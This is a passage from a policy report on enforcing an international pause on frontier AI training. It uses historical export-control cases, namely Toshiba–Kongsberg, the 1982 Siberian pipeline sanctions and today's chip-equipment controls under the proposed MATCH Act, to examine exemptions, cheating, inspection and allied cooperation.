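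**Defence.** If a halt exempted military work, a company could move its engineers and chips into a defence project and carry on. But few governments would want allies in their military laboratories. The coalition could apply the same compute limits to military training and let inspectors measure only chips, electricity and cabling, without seeing what the models are for. Armed forces would keep their existing models and could build small specialised ones. They would have to reveal where their computing is and how much they have, and accept that a rival outside the coalition might build something stronger.

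A laboratory that wants a large training run will describe it as scientific research, so the stated purpose is a poor test for an exemption. Inspectors could look at the training data instead. A model that learns only from protein structures or weather records is unlikely to become a general planner, whereas one that learns from the whole internet might. The rule would therefore forbid general text and computer code in any exempted run. Scientists would lose the next generation of general-purpose assistants, which might have helped them more than any narrow tool. Mathematics would be a hard case because a system that proves theorems well may also reason well about other things.

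The methyl bromide procedure fits medicine quite well. The applicant would have to show that no existing model or smaller run could do the job. The coalition would then approve a fixed number of computing operations for one year and publish the decision, which CoCom never did. Some treatments would arrive later, and patients would die waiting for them. The coalition would probably find it hardest to refuse medical requests, because these patients could be identified, while nobody could point to the disaster that a refusal had prevented.

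The coalition could help followers catch up to a common level without letting each one train its own frontier model. It could guarantee them the use of existing models, though they would still depend on American companies, or it could let them train one model together under inspection. Joint training would create one new team with frontier skills rather than four or five, but the governments would have to share a model that none of them controlled and give up the national champions that many of them wanted.

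A government could exempt a favoured company by having the threshold set just above that company's model. The company would need no formal exemption because it would never break the rule. Scher and colleagues would let members change the thresholds later, so every government would have a chance to ask for a higher one. The MIRI draft cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, raising the threshold tenfold to spare one company would give all developers the equivalent of about two years of progress in methods.

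To prevent this, members could agree on how to calculate the threshold before anyone works out which models it would cover. Afterwards a majority could lower it, but only a unanimous vote could raise it. CoCom's record suggests that unanimity would restrain the smaller members more than it would restrain the United States, so the coalition might also need a minimum waiting period before any increase. The drawback is that if the danger turned out to be smaller than members had feared, one government could block an increase and keep harmless work illegal for years.

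## The Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

A company that cannot get an exception may lie to its own government. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, lied to theirs in order to sell the Soviet Union machines for cutting ship propellers. CoCom banned the sale because the machines could make propellers for quieter submarines. Japan and Norway relied on the West's ability to find Soviet submarines, yet six years passed between the first contract and the police raid that exposed the sale.

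### The contracts and the false papers

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool. Each axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn the tool or the metal, and a machine that controls many axes at once can carve the twisted blades of a quiet propeller. CoCom allowed sales of machines with no more than two axes.

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) traces the Soviet interest to John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy, which had warned Moscow that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, which brought in its usual export broker, C. Itoh.

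The parties signed five contracts in 1981. C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines, with service and spare parts for five years. Kongsberg's trading subsidiary sold Tekmashimport the computer controller and agreed with Toshiba Machine to supply controllers for fitting before shipment. In the last two contracts, Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine promised Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

The main contract ran to 120 pages and described legal two-axis machines, but a secret protocol promised the Soviets nine-axis ones, according to a 1987 magazine article in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Trade*. Kongsberg's controller made the deception easier because it was often used on two-axis machines, and a few almost undetectable wiring changes would let it control nine axes. In May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for a licence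 to export a two-axis model, supposedly for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, and MITI quickly approved it. Customs officers did not look inside the crates when the machines left Yokohama in 1983.

A second sale followed. The table combines details from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) and The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*.

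| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Date of deal | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Machines | Four, with nine axes, for propellers up to 30 feet across | Four smaller ones, with five axes |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| Declared as | Two-axis boring and drilling machines | Drilling machines |
| Reached Leningrad | 1983 | 1984 |

Toshiba Machine left Kongsberg out of the second deal. Its parent company, Toshiba Corporation, hired lawyers to investigate. The lawyers found that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sales. They concluded that Wako Koeki knew about the deception but C. Itoh apparently did not.

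### A letter and a year of denials

Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. According to the 1987 article, Hitori Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, fell out with his employer, resigned and wrote to CoCom's chairman in December 1985. He said he felt remorse, but Wrubel reports that Japanese officials claimed he had first demanded money for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had worked out the sale from a series of clues. These accounts are compatible, as the letter probably came first and American intelligence then made it harder to ignore.

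The chairman showed the letter to Japan's delegate. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied everything while its employees destroyed documents. In March 1986 the delegate told the chairman that the accusation was baseless. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a memoir by a CIA analyst who worked on the affair, describes what followed. The United States showed Japan intelligence about the sale in 1986, and a senior Pentagon official brought better evidence to Tokyo that December. Japan rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987, after the United States presented its case at a CoCom meeting in Paris, but Japan issued another denial. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone, who was about to visit Washington, ordered a full inquiry only after American newspapers published the story in March. Police seized Toshiba Machine's files on 30 April, and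 employees began to confess.

MITI had accepted the denials partly because its export control system relied on trust. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied Japan's controls almost three years later, writes that officials expected companies to file truthful applications and companies expected quick, fair decisions in return. A handful of inspectors processed about 200,000 applications a year. The ministry's legal position was also weak, because a Tokyo court had ruled in 1969 that it could restrict exports only for economic reasons. Its CoCom controls therefore depended on companies choosing not to challenge them.

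MITI was also responsible for promoting Japanese industry, and no other ministry reviewed its licences. MITI had once let a shipbuilder sell the Soviet Union a $48.6 million floating dock, even though Japan's Defence Agency had warned of its military uses. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that a MITI official wrote Toshiba Machine a memo on ways around the CoCom rules. If these reports were accurate, MITI's failure went beyond trusting a dishonest company.

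### The trail through other allies

Toshiba Machine's employees told investigators that other countries were breaking the rules too. While installing their own machines in Leningrad, they had seen one from the French company Forest Line cutting a sharply twisted propeller.

The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported that Norwegian police had found a wider trade between 1974 and 1984, in which Kongsberg's subsidiary supplied 140 computerised controllers that ended up in the Soviet Union or China. Most went first to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own milling machines and re-exported them. The police also gave Washington information about possible breaches by American companies. Some of the 140 sales were probably legal, since CoCom permitted two-axis machines, but US Senate staff still spent two days pressing representatives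 of France, Italy, West Germany, Britain and Japan to investigate.

A company tempted to cheat could therefore believe that its competitors were already cheating. This belief can spread through a coalition even when it is only partly true, and CoCom's secrecy made it hard to disprove.

### Penalties and the argument over sanctions

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Wako Koeki received a warning letter. The chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned, although the company maintained that it had known nothing about the sales.

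The criminal penalties were light. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $15,700) for contracts worth $28 million and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the convictions covered only later deliveries of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed.

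Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and replaced the parent company's chief executive. Police investigated eight people but charged only one before Norway's two-year limit expired in June 1987.

Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports for two to five years. IBM, General Electric, Motorola and other large American companies lobbied against the ban because they depended on Toshiba's products. Apple, for example, had no other source for one of its printers.

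The Reagan administration also opposed mandatory sanctions. It argued in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) that allies would have less reason to help investigate if cooperation led to foreign sanctions on their own companies, and that they might retaliate. It also warned that precise rules about punishment could show exporters how to stay just within them. The administration preferred vague standards and the discretion to punish severely. In a September statement (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1987), it argued that the real problem was weak national controls, which only the allied governments could fix.

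Those governments were already strengthening their controls, but under threat of American sanctions. Japan's cabinet approved tougher penalties a month after the Senate vote, and Norway published its police findings partly to prevent American legislation. The threat probably had more effect than the sanctions themselves, which began more than a year after Japan changed its law.

The final measures were much milder than the Senate's version. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred the US government from buying from both parent companies and both subsidiaries for three years, with exceptions. The import ban covered only the subsidiaries, one of which Norway had already closed, so Toshiba Corporation could keep selling televisions and computers to Americans.

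In August 1987 the CIA told officials it had strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, had also been sending chipmaking technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied it. Officials in Washington who wanted the quarrel to end pressed the CIA to revise its assessment, and one argued that the agency should report only what it could prove in court. An American-led AI halt could face the same problem, because American officials might not want to hear that an important ally was cheating.

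### Japan's reforms

Japan amended its foreign trade law in September 1987. The amendment gave MITI clear authority to restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security, which removed the problem created by the 1969 ruling. It raised both the maximum prison sentence and the time limit for prosecution from three years to five. It also made attempted violations a crime and let MITI ban an offender from exporting for up to three years instead of one.

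MITI increased its export-control staff from 40 to 103 within about a year. It also asked exporters to set up internal compliance programmes. Nearly 2,200 companies did so, but by the time of the Nomos study, MITI had checked and approved only about 700. MITI, which had worked alone on export controls, also began to meet regularly with other ministries about them.

These figures measure effort, and Nomos gives little evidence of how many violations the new system prevented or caught. The end of the Cold War then removed much of the trade that would have tested it. A later case is discouraging. In 2006 Japanese police arrested executives of Mitutoyo, a maker of precision measuring machines, for exporting equipment without a licence. The company had made its machines appear less accurate than they were, much as Toshiba Machine had understated the number of axes on its own. Japan prosecuted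 this time, but only after international nuclear inspectors had found one of the machines in Libya.

### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

King's College London found claims of damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets gained seven to ten years of propeller development and that countering this would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. Tech Monitor, summarising a New York Times investigation, gives a figure of $1 billion for new sensors.

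Soviet submarines were becoming quieter before the machines arrived. The improved Victor III class entered service in the late 1970s. In June 1985 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, said that the Soviets had been narrowing a gap that was significant ten years earlier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy*. Toshiba Machine's equipment had been in Leningrad for two years at most by then, which was too short to explain a decade of progress. Submarine noise also comes from pumps, gears and other machinery inside the hull, not only from propellers.

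In *Toshiba*, an unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that the submarines became silent only after Toshiba's machines were installed, even though French machines were already in place. Other American officials contradicted this timing. The CIA analyst recalls that some in the Defense Department were using the case to seek more money for submarines and anti-submarine technology, which gave them a reason to emphasise the damage.

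The machines probably helped the Soviets make good propellers faster and more consistently, so the sale did real harm. But Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the sale, and nobody has separated its effect from the effects of spying, French machines and Soviet engineering. A halt coalition would face similar disputes when it tried to set a penalty in proportion to the damage. If a company secretly trained a stronger model, its government could argue that a rival outside the coalition would soon have built one anyway.

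### What would carry over to AI

Toshiba Machine kept the revenue from the sale, while the harm fell on the navies of the whole alliance. Even if the sale caused only $1 billion of damage, that was about 35 times what the Soviets paid. Japan bore part of the harm as an ally, but uncovering the sale would also have embarrassed MITI. In Norway, the government owned Kongsberg, the company under suspicion, and King's College London reports that this made investigators reluctant to look further.

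The export ban was harsher than the court's fine. King's College London estimates that the ban cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million in lost exports, while the two contracts were worth $28 million. If the company expected the same profit margin on both and ignored the damage to its reputation, cheating would have been worthwhile as long as it thought the chance of punishment was below about 28 percent. It could easily have thought so, because there were so few inspectors and the ministry believed its denials. A coalition could raise the fine, but having someone other than the home ministry investigate might help more.

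Chip distributors are the closest modern parallel. They too can give a false buyer or destination and route goods through middlemen. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up, and officials said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. AI chips are easier to divert than Toshiba's machines. Each machine weighed more than 220 tonnes, and engineers had to travel to Leningrad to install and service it. A smuggler can split thousands of chips among many shipments, and the buyer can run them without the manufacturer's help.

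An AI company that trained a forbidden model in its own country would need no export licence, middleman or foreign buyer, so customs officers would have nothing to inspect. It would still need a large data centre, a lot of electricity and skilled staff, any of whom might report the company, as Kumagai did. A coalition could let such people report directly to its own inspectors and protect their jobs and legal status. CoCom passed Kumagai's letter to Japan's delegate, and MITI then passed the question to Toshiba Machine, so the reply in effect came from the accused company.

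The Soviets had used the first machines for more than three years before the police arrived. A company with a very large cluster of AI chips could break the MIRI draft's training limit within hours. Inspectors would therefore need access to a suspect data centre before its government had finished checking the accusation with the company.

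## The Siberian pipeline dispute

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg hid their sales from their own governments. In the summer of 1982, by contrast, Britain and France ordered companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline despite an American ban, and Italy and West Germany backed companies that supplied it. The United States penalised the companies, then dropped the ban after five months.

### Gas in exchange for equipment

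The pipeline would run about 3,000 miles from the Urengoi field in Siberia and carry up to 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year to Western Europe. The Soviet Union had the gas but needed Western pipe, compressors and credit. European banks would lend it money to spend at European factories, and it would repay them with earnings from 25 years of gas sales.

The banks disguised part of the interest on the West German loans. According to *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), the nominal rate was 7.8 percent, but the Soviets also paid above-market prices for the equipment, which raised the real cost to about 9.6 percent. That was still less than banks were charging one another. France subsidised its loans openly.

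The table combines figures from Hardt and Gold, from the Congressional Research Service (1982) and from Dziggel (2016), in *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions*.

| Country | New Soviet gas, billion cubic metres a year | Main equipment orders |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 10.5 | 47 turbines from AEG-Kanis ($265 million); compressor stations and probably pipe from Mannesmann |
| France | 8 | Compressors from Creusot-Loire and Dresser-France; computer controls from Thomson-CSF |
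| Italy | 8.5, awaiting approval | 19 compressor stations from Nuovo Pignone ($560 million) |
| Britain | None | 21 turbines from John Brown Engineering |

The continental governments wanted the gas because the oil shocks of the 1970s had made them wary of Middle Eastern oil. All four governments wanted the orders because Europe was in recession. AEG-Kanis's parent company was close to bankruptcy and filed for receivership that August. According to War on the Rocks, losing the contract could have put John Brown out of business and eliminated thousands of British jobs.

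The compressor stations also relied on an American design. General Electric held the patents on the rotors, the spinning parts of the turbines. Only one of its European licensees, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, had the facilities to make the rotors.

### From sanctions to blocking orders

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress Solidarity, an independent trade union. President Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December he stopped exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, giving the allies five hours' notice, according to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019). General Electric lost $175 million in orders for rotors and other parts.

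West Germany had promised not to undercut the American sanctions. In January its economics minister said that the promise covered only new contracts in which an American company was the main contractor. General Electric was a subcontractor, so Alsthom could take over its work.

The State Department then tried to negotiate a deal in which the Europeans would make credit to the Soviet Union more expensive and the United States would leave existing pipeline contracts alone. The United States would also help France support the franc. The Defense Department opposed any deal, and Reagan refused to honour the part about the franc. The French president, François Mitterrand, announced that France had done all it would do. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licences.

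At first the companies prepared to obey, because they valued their American business more than the Soviet contracts, but their governments intervened. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 allows ministers to forbid companies to comply with foreign trade measures. The trade secretary made an order under it on 30 June (Hansard, 1982), and in early August he directed four companies, including John Brown, to honour their contracts.

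France told its companies in July that deliveries must go ahead on schedule. Dresser-France's parent company in Texas ordered it to stop work, so the French government used a 1959 law to requisition its services. Dresser-France then had to disobey either the French or the US government. Nephew borrows the term "negative bandwagoning" to describe how each European government's defiance encouraged the others.

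Washington punished the companies as the shipments left:

| Shipment, 1982 | American penalty |
|---|---|
| France, August: three compressors | Dresser-France and Creusot-Loire lost access to all American goods, services and technology |
| Italy, September: two compressors | Nuovo Pignone lost access to American oil and gas equipment and technology |
| Britain, September: six turbines | The same for John Brown and three subsidiaries |
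| West Germany, October: two turbines | The same for AEG-Kanis and three Mannesmann companies |

The penalties became milder after the first case because four senior officials, including the secretaries of state and commerce, advised Reagan to soften them. A complete ban also hurt the American companies that sold to the offenders. In late September the House of Representatives passed a bill to end the sanctions, but an amendment required the president to certify first that the Soviets used no forced labour on the projects concerned, which he was unlikely to do. Reagan lifted the December and June measures himself on 13 November.

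### Whose law applied

The United States claimed authority over subsidiaries because Americans owned them, and over licensees because they had accepted American technology on American terms. The Europeans replied that a company has the nationality of the country where it is registered, whoever owns it. The European Community's foreign ministers called the June extension a violation of international law. In September a Dutch court took a similar view and ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. American judges twice refused to suspend the penalties on Dresser, but Reagan lifted the sanctions before any of them ruled on whether the law reached that far.

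A separate grievance was that the ban applied to contracts the companies had already signed. Some companies already had the American parts in their factories, and if they delivered late, the Soviets could cancel the whole order and leave them with unsold turbines. George Shultz, who became secretary of state in July, responded to this complaint in a meeting recorded in the minutes of the National Security Council (1982). He said he had reminded the British foreign secretary that the recent sanctions on Argentina, imposed during the Falklands War, broke many contracts. That was a fair reply to anyone who thought contracts should never be broken, but the British objected mainly to a foreign government breaking them.

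In 1985 Congress restricted the president's power to use foreign-policy controls against existing contracts. It did not stop the United States from applying its controls outside its borders, as it now does with chips and chipmaking machines. A halt would disrupt far larger contracts than the pipeline ban did, including SK hynix's five-year supply agreements. If each ally cancelled its own companies' contracts under its own law, the companies could no longer object that a foreign government was controlling them, but they could still claim compensation.

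### American grain and Soviet gas

The Europeans also accused Washington of protecting its own exporters. President Carter had restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan. Reagan campaigned against the embargo and ended it in April 1981. After the Polish crackdown he postponed talks on a new long-term grain agreement but allowed sales to continue. On 30 July 1982, six weeks after extending the pipeline ban, he authorised officials to seek a one-year extension of the old agreement and to discuss additional sales, according to the Reagan Library (1982). His agriculture secretary thought the United States would probably sell the Soviets more grain that year than ever before.

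Rees told Parliament that he had raised this "anomaly" with the American commerce secretary and that the explanation had not entirely persuaded him. Reagan's cabinet had noticed it too. In July, according to National Security Council minutes, Shultz said that negotiating a new grain agreement would be inconsistent with the sanctions, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the same of extending the old one. The trade representative warned that no issue was more sensitive among farmers. Reagan replied that grain had never been part of the sanctions.

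An earlier episode had made Japan suspicious as well. In 1981 Reagan asked the Japanese government to stop Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days after Japan agreed, the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, to sell similar machines. The licence forbade their use on the export pipeline. Caterpillar eventually lost the business, because the December sanctions blocked its sales while Komatsu went ahead, but the licence had already made a bad impression on Japan.

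The administration argued that gas was different from grain because the Soviets spent foreign currency on grain, whereas gas would earn it for them. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that these earnings could reach $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s. Moscow could also threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis. Washington offered American coal and help with nuclear power as substitutes.

The Europeans answered that the new gas would supply less than 4 percent of the European Community's energy. West Germany said that if the gas were cut off, it could replace almost all of it with Dutch and Norwegian gas and standby fuels, but France and Italy could not yet do the same. The distinction between gas and grain made economic sense, and the concern about dependence was reasonable. But the policy also spared American farmers, and some officials had wanted to stop the pipeline long before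 the Polish crackdown, so the allies had reason to think that Poland was a pretext.

### What each side obtained

When Reagan lifted the sanctions, he said that the allies had agreed on stronger measures. In his radio address, which the Reagan Library has published, he listed the main ones:

- The allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied Western alternatives.
- They would strengthen controls on strategic goods.
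- They would monitor lending to the Soviet Union and try to align their export credit policies.

According to National Security Council minutes, Weinberger had told colleagues four days earlier that, apart from the pause in gas contracts, the deal was "an agreement to consider an agreement". Shultz thought more highly of it but conceded that work on the strategic controls was already under way. Several governments wanted written assurances that gas contracts they were already negotiating would not count as new. The British and French foreign ministers denied that the United States had lifted the sanctions in return for anything.

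The clearest gain was on credit. Industrial countries raised the minimum interest rate on official loans to the Soviet Union, but they had agreed to do so by May 1982, before Reagan extended the ban. American diplomats had used the threat of an extension in bargaining, so the threat may have achieved more than the extension itself. The energy study led to a declaration in May 1983 that countries should avoid undue dependence on any one supplier of gas, but the declaration set no binding limit. European buyers later signed large contracts for Norwegian gas, as Washington had wanted, though they also had commercial reasons to do so.

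The Europeans kept their contracts, and their companies signed another $1.5 billion in contracts with the Soviet Union over the next six months. American exporters found European customers more reluctant to rely on them. Soviet gas began to reach France under the new contract in January 1984, although much of the compressor equipment was still missing. The administration had predicted a delay of up to two years, while the CIA had expected the Soviets to deliver on time by using other gas fields and equipment. Shultz wanted to lift the sanctions before the Soviets finished the pipeline, because otherwise the sanctions would look like a failure.

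### Whether the leader must pay first

In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, the political scientist Lisa Martin (1993) examines why some countries join another's sanctions and others don't. She starts from the free-rider problem, in which one country usually leads and the others would rather keep trading. The leader therefore offers them benefits or threatens them with penalties, but this works only if they believe it will follow through. A leader that has adopted costly sanctions, or committed itself through an international institution, would be embarrassed at home and abroad if it backed down, so its promises and threats are easier to believe.

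Across 99 cases of sanctions after 1945, Martin found more cooperation when the sanctions cost the leading country more. This does not prove that the higher costs caused the cooperation, because leading countries probably accept higher costs when a threat is serious, and a serious threat gives allies their own reasons to join.

The pipeline dispute fits her argument fairly well. The United States bore some costs, but they fell on a few companies. General Electric lost an order worth $175 million, while Soviet purchases of American farm products were worth $1.57 billion, about nine times as much, according to a 1982 news report held by the Bentley Historical Library. Reagan would not give up those farm sales. American promises were also less credible because he had backed out of the bargain over the franc, and opposition in Congress made American threats less credible too.

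Carter's embargo is a rough test of whether giving up grain sales would have been enough to win the allies' cooperation in 1982. The United States bore a large and visible cost in 1980, and its allies did more than they would in 1982. CoCom stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, and the European Community, Canada and Australia promised not to replace the missing American grain. But Argentina sold the Soviets grain, and West Germany kept negotiating for the pipeline. A leader's sacrifice therefore seems to help win modest concessions, but it did not persuade an ally to give up a project it valued highly. Two episodes are too few to show whether such a sacrifice is necessary.

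Drezner (2000) notes that statistical studies have found either no link or a negative link between cooperation and successful sanctions. This is a good reason to doubt that the United States needed European help to pressure Moscow. It is less relevant to an AI halt, which also aims to restrain the allies themselves.

In an American-led halt, an exemption for American companies or the Pentagon's models would be the equivalent of the grain sales. South Korea would have little reason to give up memory sales while the United States continued its most valuable AI work. If the United States stopped its largest training runs first, under inspection, South Korea would lose that objection, but the United States would still have to persuade it that the danger justified the lost sales.

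### Judgments after 2022

For decades the American warning about gas looked exaggerated, because Moscow never imposed a general cut-off on Western Europe during the Cold War. Nephew, writing in 2019, treats the dispute mainly as a warning against American unilateralism. By 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports and more than half of Germany's. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it cut most of those deliveries and European energy prices soared, which made Reagan's concern about dependence seem far better founded.

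Reagan's sanctions might not have prevented the 2022 crisis. Germany's exposure owed much to later choices, including the Nord Stream pipeline that opened in 2011 and the failure to build terminals for liquefied gas. The Dutch field that had served as West Germany's reserve was also close to shutting down. The American warning in 1982 was sound, but the danger was forty years away, and the US government wanted the Europeans to give up orders immediately.

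Allies considering a halt would face a similar choice between accepting a certain loss and risking a disputed danger. Germany replaced most of its Russian gas within about a year, at great expense, once the threat was obvious. A government that waited for equally obvious evidence of danger from superintelligence might not have that much time to respond.

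## Chip-equipment controls and the MATCH Act

The United States is trying to control what allied companies sell to a rival, as it did in 1982. Since 2022 it has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to keep China from buying the machines it needs to make advanced AI chips, and Congress may soon impose American rules on both countries. This is the closest current test of whether allies will give up AI-related business at American request. It is an easier test than a halt would be, because nobody has asked the Dutch or the Japanese to stop their own AI work.

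### From the American rules to the allied ones

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans, including those working for foreign companies, to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. American toolmakers such as Lam Research pulled engineers out of Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep serving many of the same customers with non-American staff.

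The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms. In July Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print a chip's pattern by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. ASML has never shipped its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China.

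Washington then widened its rules twice more, and the Dutch followed at least part of the way:

| American rule | Closest allied measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: equipment for advanced chips | Japan, July 2023 | 9 months |
| | Netherlands, September 2023 | 11 months |
| October 2023: older immersion machines | Netherlands, September 2024 | 11 months |
| December 2024: a longer list of equipment | Netherlands, April 2025, for some measuring and inspection tools | 4 months |

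ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the same pattern, in which the United States moves first and gives the other two time to catch up. It adds that Congress now considers this grace period over.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The foreign direct product rule requires a foreign company to get an American licence for certain goods made with American technology, even if the goods never enter the United States. In 2020 Washington used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. The MATCH Act would in effect end that exemption for any supplier country that did not adopt equivalent controls.

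The United States and the Netherlands, for example, have both claimed authority over exports of ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion lithography machine. A Chinese factory can use it to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. In October 2023 Washington began to require a licence for sales to factories that did this, under a rule on foreign goods containing American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained authority over the machine by adopting the American restriction itself, and ASML now applies to The Hague for licences.

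Suppose Congress passed the bill as its sponsors introduced it in the House, and the Dutch refused to tighten their rules further. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would then apply to the NXT:1980i as follows:

1. Officials check whether the bill covers the machine. It covers every DUV immersion machine, however precisely or imprecisely it aligns one layer of a chip with the next.
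2. They look for a link to American technology. One link is enough. The machine may be the direct product of American technology or software, or come from a plant that is. It may contain any controlled American part at all. Or it may contain a chip, since the bill presumes that American technology or equipment helped to design or produce it. ASML's light source comes from California, and the machine is full of chips.
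3. They look at the destination. Any buyer in China counts, except an existing factory that a company from outside China and the other listed countries owns and operates. ASML could still supply a Korean company's existing plant in China.
4. ASML must apply to the Commerce Department for a licence, and the department's policy is to refuse.
5. If ASML ships the machine anyway, the United States can fine the company, seize assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk.

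The bill would also let officials restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components. They could then control the light source without claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine.

Cutting ASML off would be drastic because, without the Californian light source, it could not finish machines for any customer, including Intel and the American memory maker Micron. A threat of a fine, or one limited to a particular sale, is therefore more credible than a threat to cut off the whole company.

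### Where the three sets of rules differ

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A long list covering most stages of chipmaking | Advanced immersion machines, some deposition tools, some measuring and inspection tools | 23 types in the 2023 measure, including cleaning, etching and lithography |
| Buyers | Extra limits on factories that make advanced chips and on blacklisted companies, even for ordinary equipment | Mainly controls equipment, and judges each buyer when it applies | Mainly controls equipment, with easier licensing for friendly countries |
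| Servicing | Americans need a licence to service machines at advanced Chinese factories | No general ban, though some parts and software need a licence | No general ban |

Servicing may be the most important difference, because a chip factory's machines need constant adjustment and spare parts. A ban on servicing would reduce what China can produce with equipment it already owns, whereas a ban on sales only limits future growth.

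ASML sold far more to China after the controls began than before. The 2025 figure uses the share given in *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the 2026 figure uses ASML's forecast.

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of its total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | about €8.8 billion | 27% |
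| 2026, forecast | about €9 billion | about 20% |

Press accounts disagree about China's share of ASML's sales in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, repeats a figure of nearly a third. The accounts probably differ because ASML publishes one regional breakdown for new machines and another for all its sales, including servicing. In 2024 China accounted for 41 percent of new machine sales and 36 percent of all sales.

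Tokyo Electron's sales to China also rose, from roughly 0.5 trillion yen in the year to March 2023 to 0.8 trillion the next year and 1.0 trillion the year after, when China accounted for about 40 percent of the company's total sales.

Loose allied rules explain only part of this. In 2023 ASML was filling Chinese orders it had postponed to serve other customers first. Chinese companies also bought early because they expected tighter controls, and much of the equipment was for making older kinds of chips, which none of the three governments had tried to stop. Still, delays in the allied rules gave buyers many months to stock up. China's share of ASML's sales has since dropped, mostly because sales elsewhere grew. In euros, forecast sales to China for 2026 are slightly above the 2025 figure.

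### What American companies complain of

The bill's sponsors say this arrangement "puts American companies last" (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). They argue that American restrictions are stricter than the allies', so when Washington forbids Lam Research to sell an etching machine, Tokyo Electron may be able to sell one instead. China then gets its factory and the American company loses the order.

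In October 2025 Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, said that a new rule would cost it about $600 million in sales in its 2026 financial year. The rule extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The estimate doesn't show how much of the lost business would have gone to a Dutch or Japanese rival. Washington suspended the rule a month later under a trade truce with China.

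American toolmakers still sold heavily to China, though. In their 2024 financial years, Applied Materials made more than a third of its sales there and Lam Research about two-fifths, similar to the shares at ASML and Tokyo Electron. The complaint is fair about particular factories and customers, but companies in all three countries were profiting from the same boom.

Each ally also has a reason not to tighten its rules alone. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that controls work only if every supplier adopts them, and that no country wants to be the first to leave such a large market. A common deadline could help, because each government would know that the others faced the same demand.

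### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for it. The House text sets this timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Start talks with allied supplier countries |
| 60 days | List the equipment and the factories that the controls cover |
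| 90 days | Tell Congress which allies have not acted, and what incentives might persuade them |
| 150 days | Certify that every allied supplier has equivalent controls, or name those that do not |

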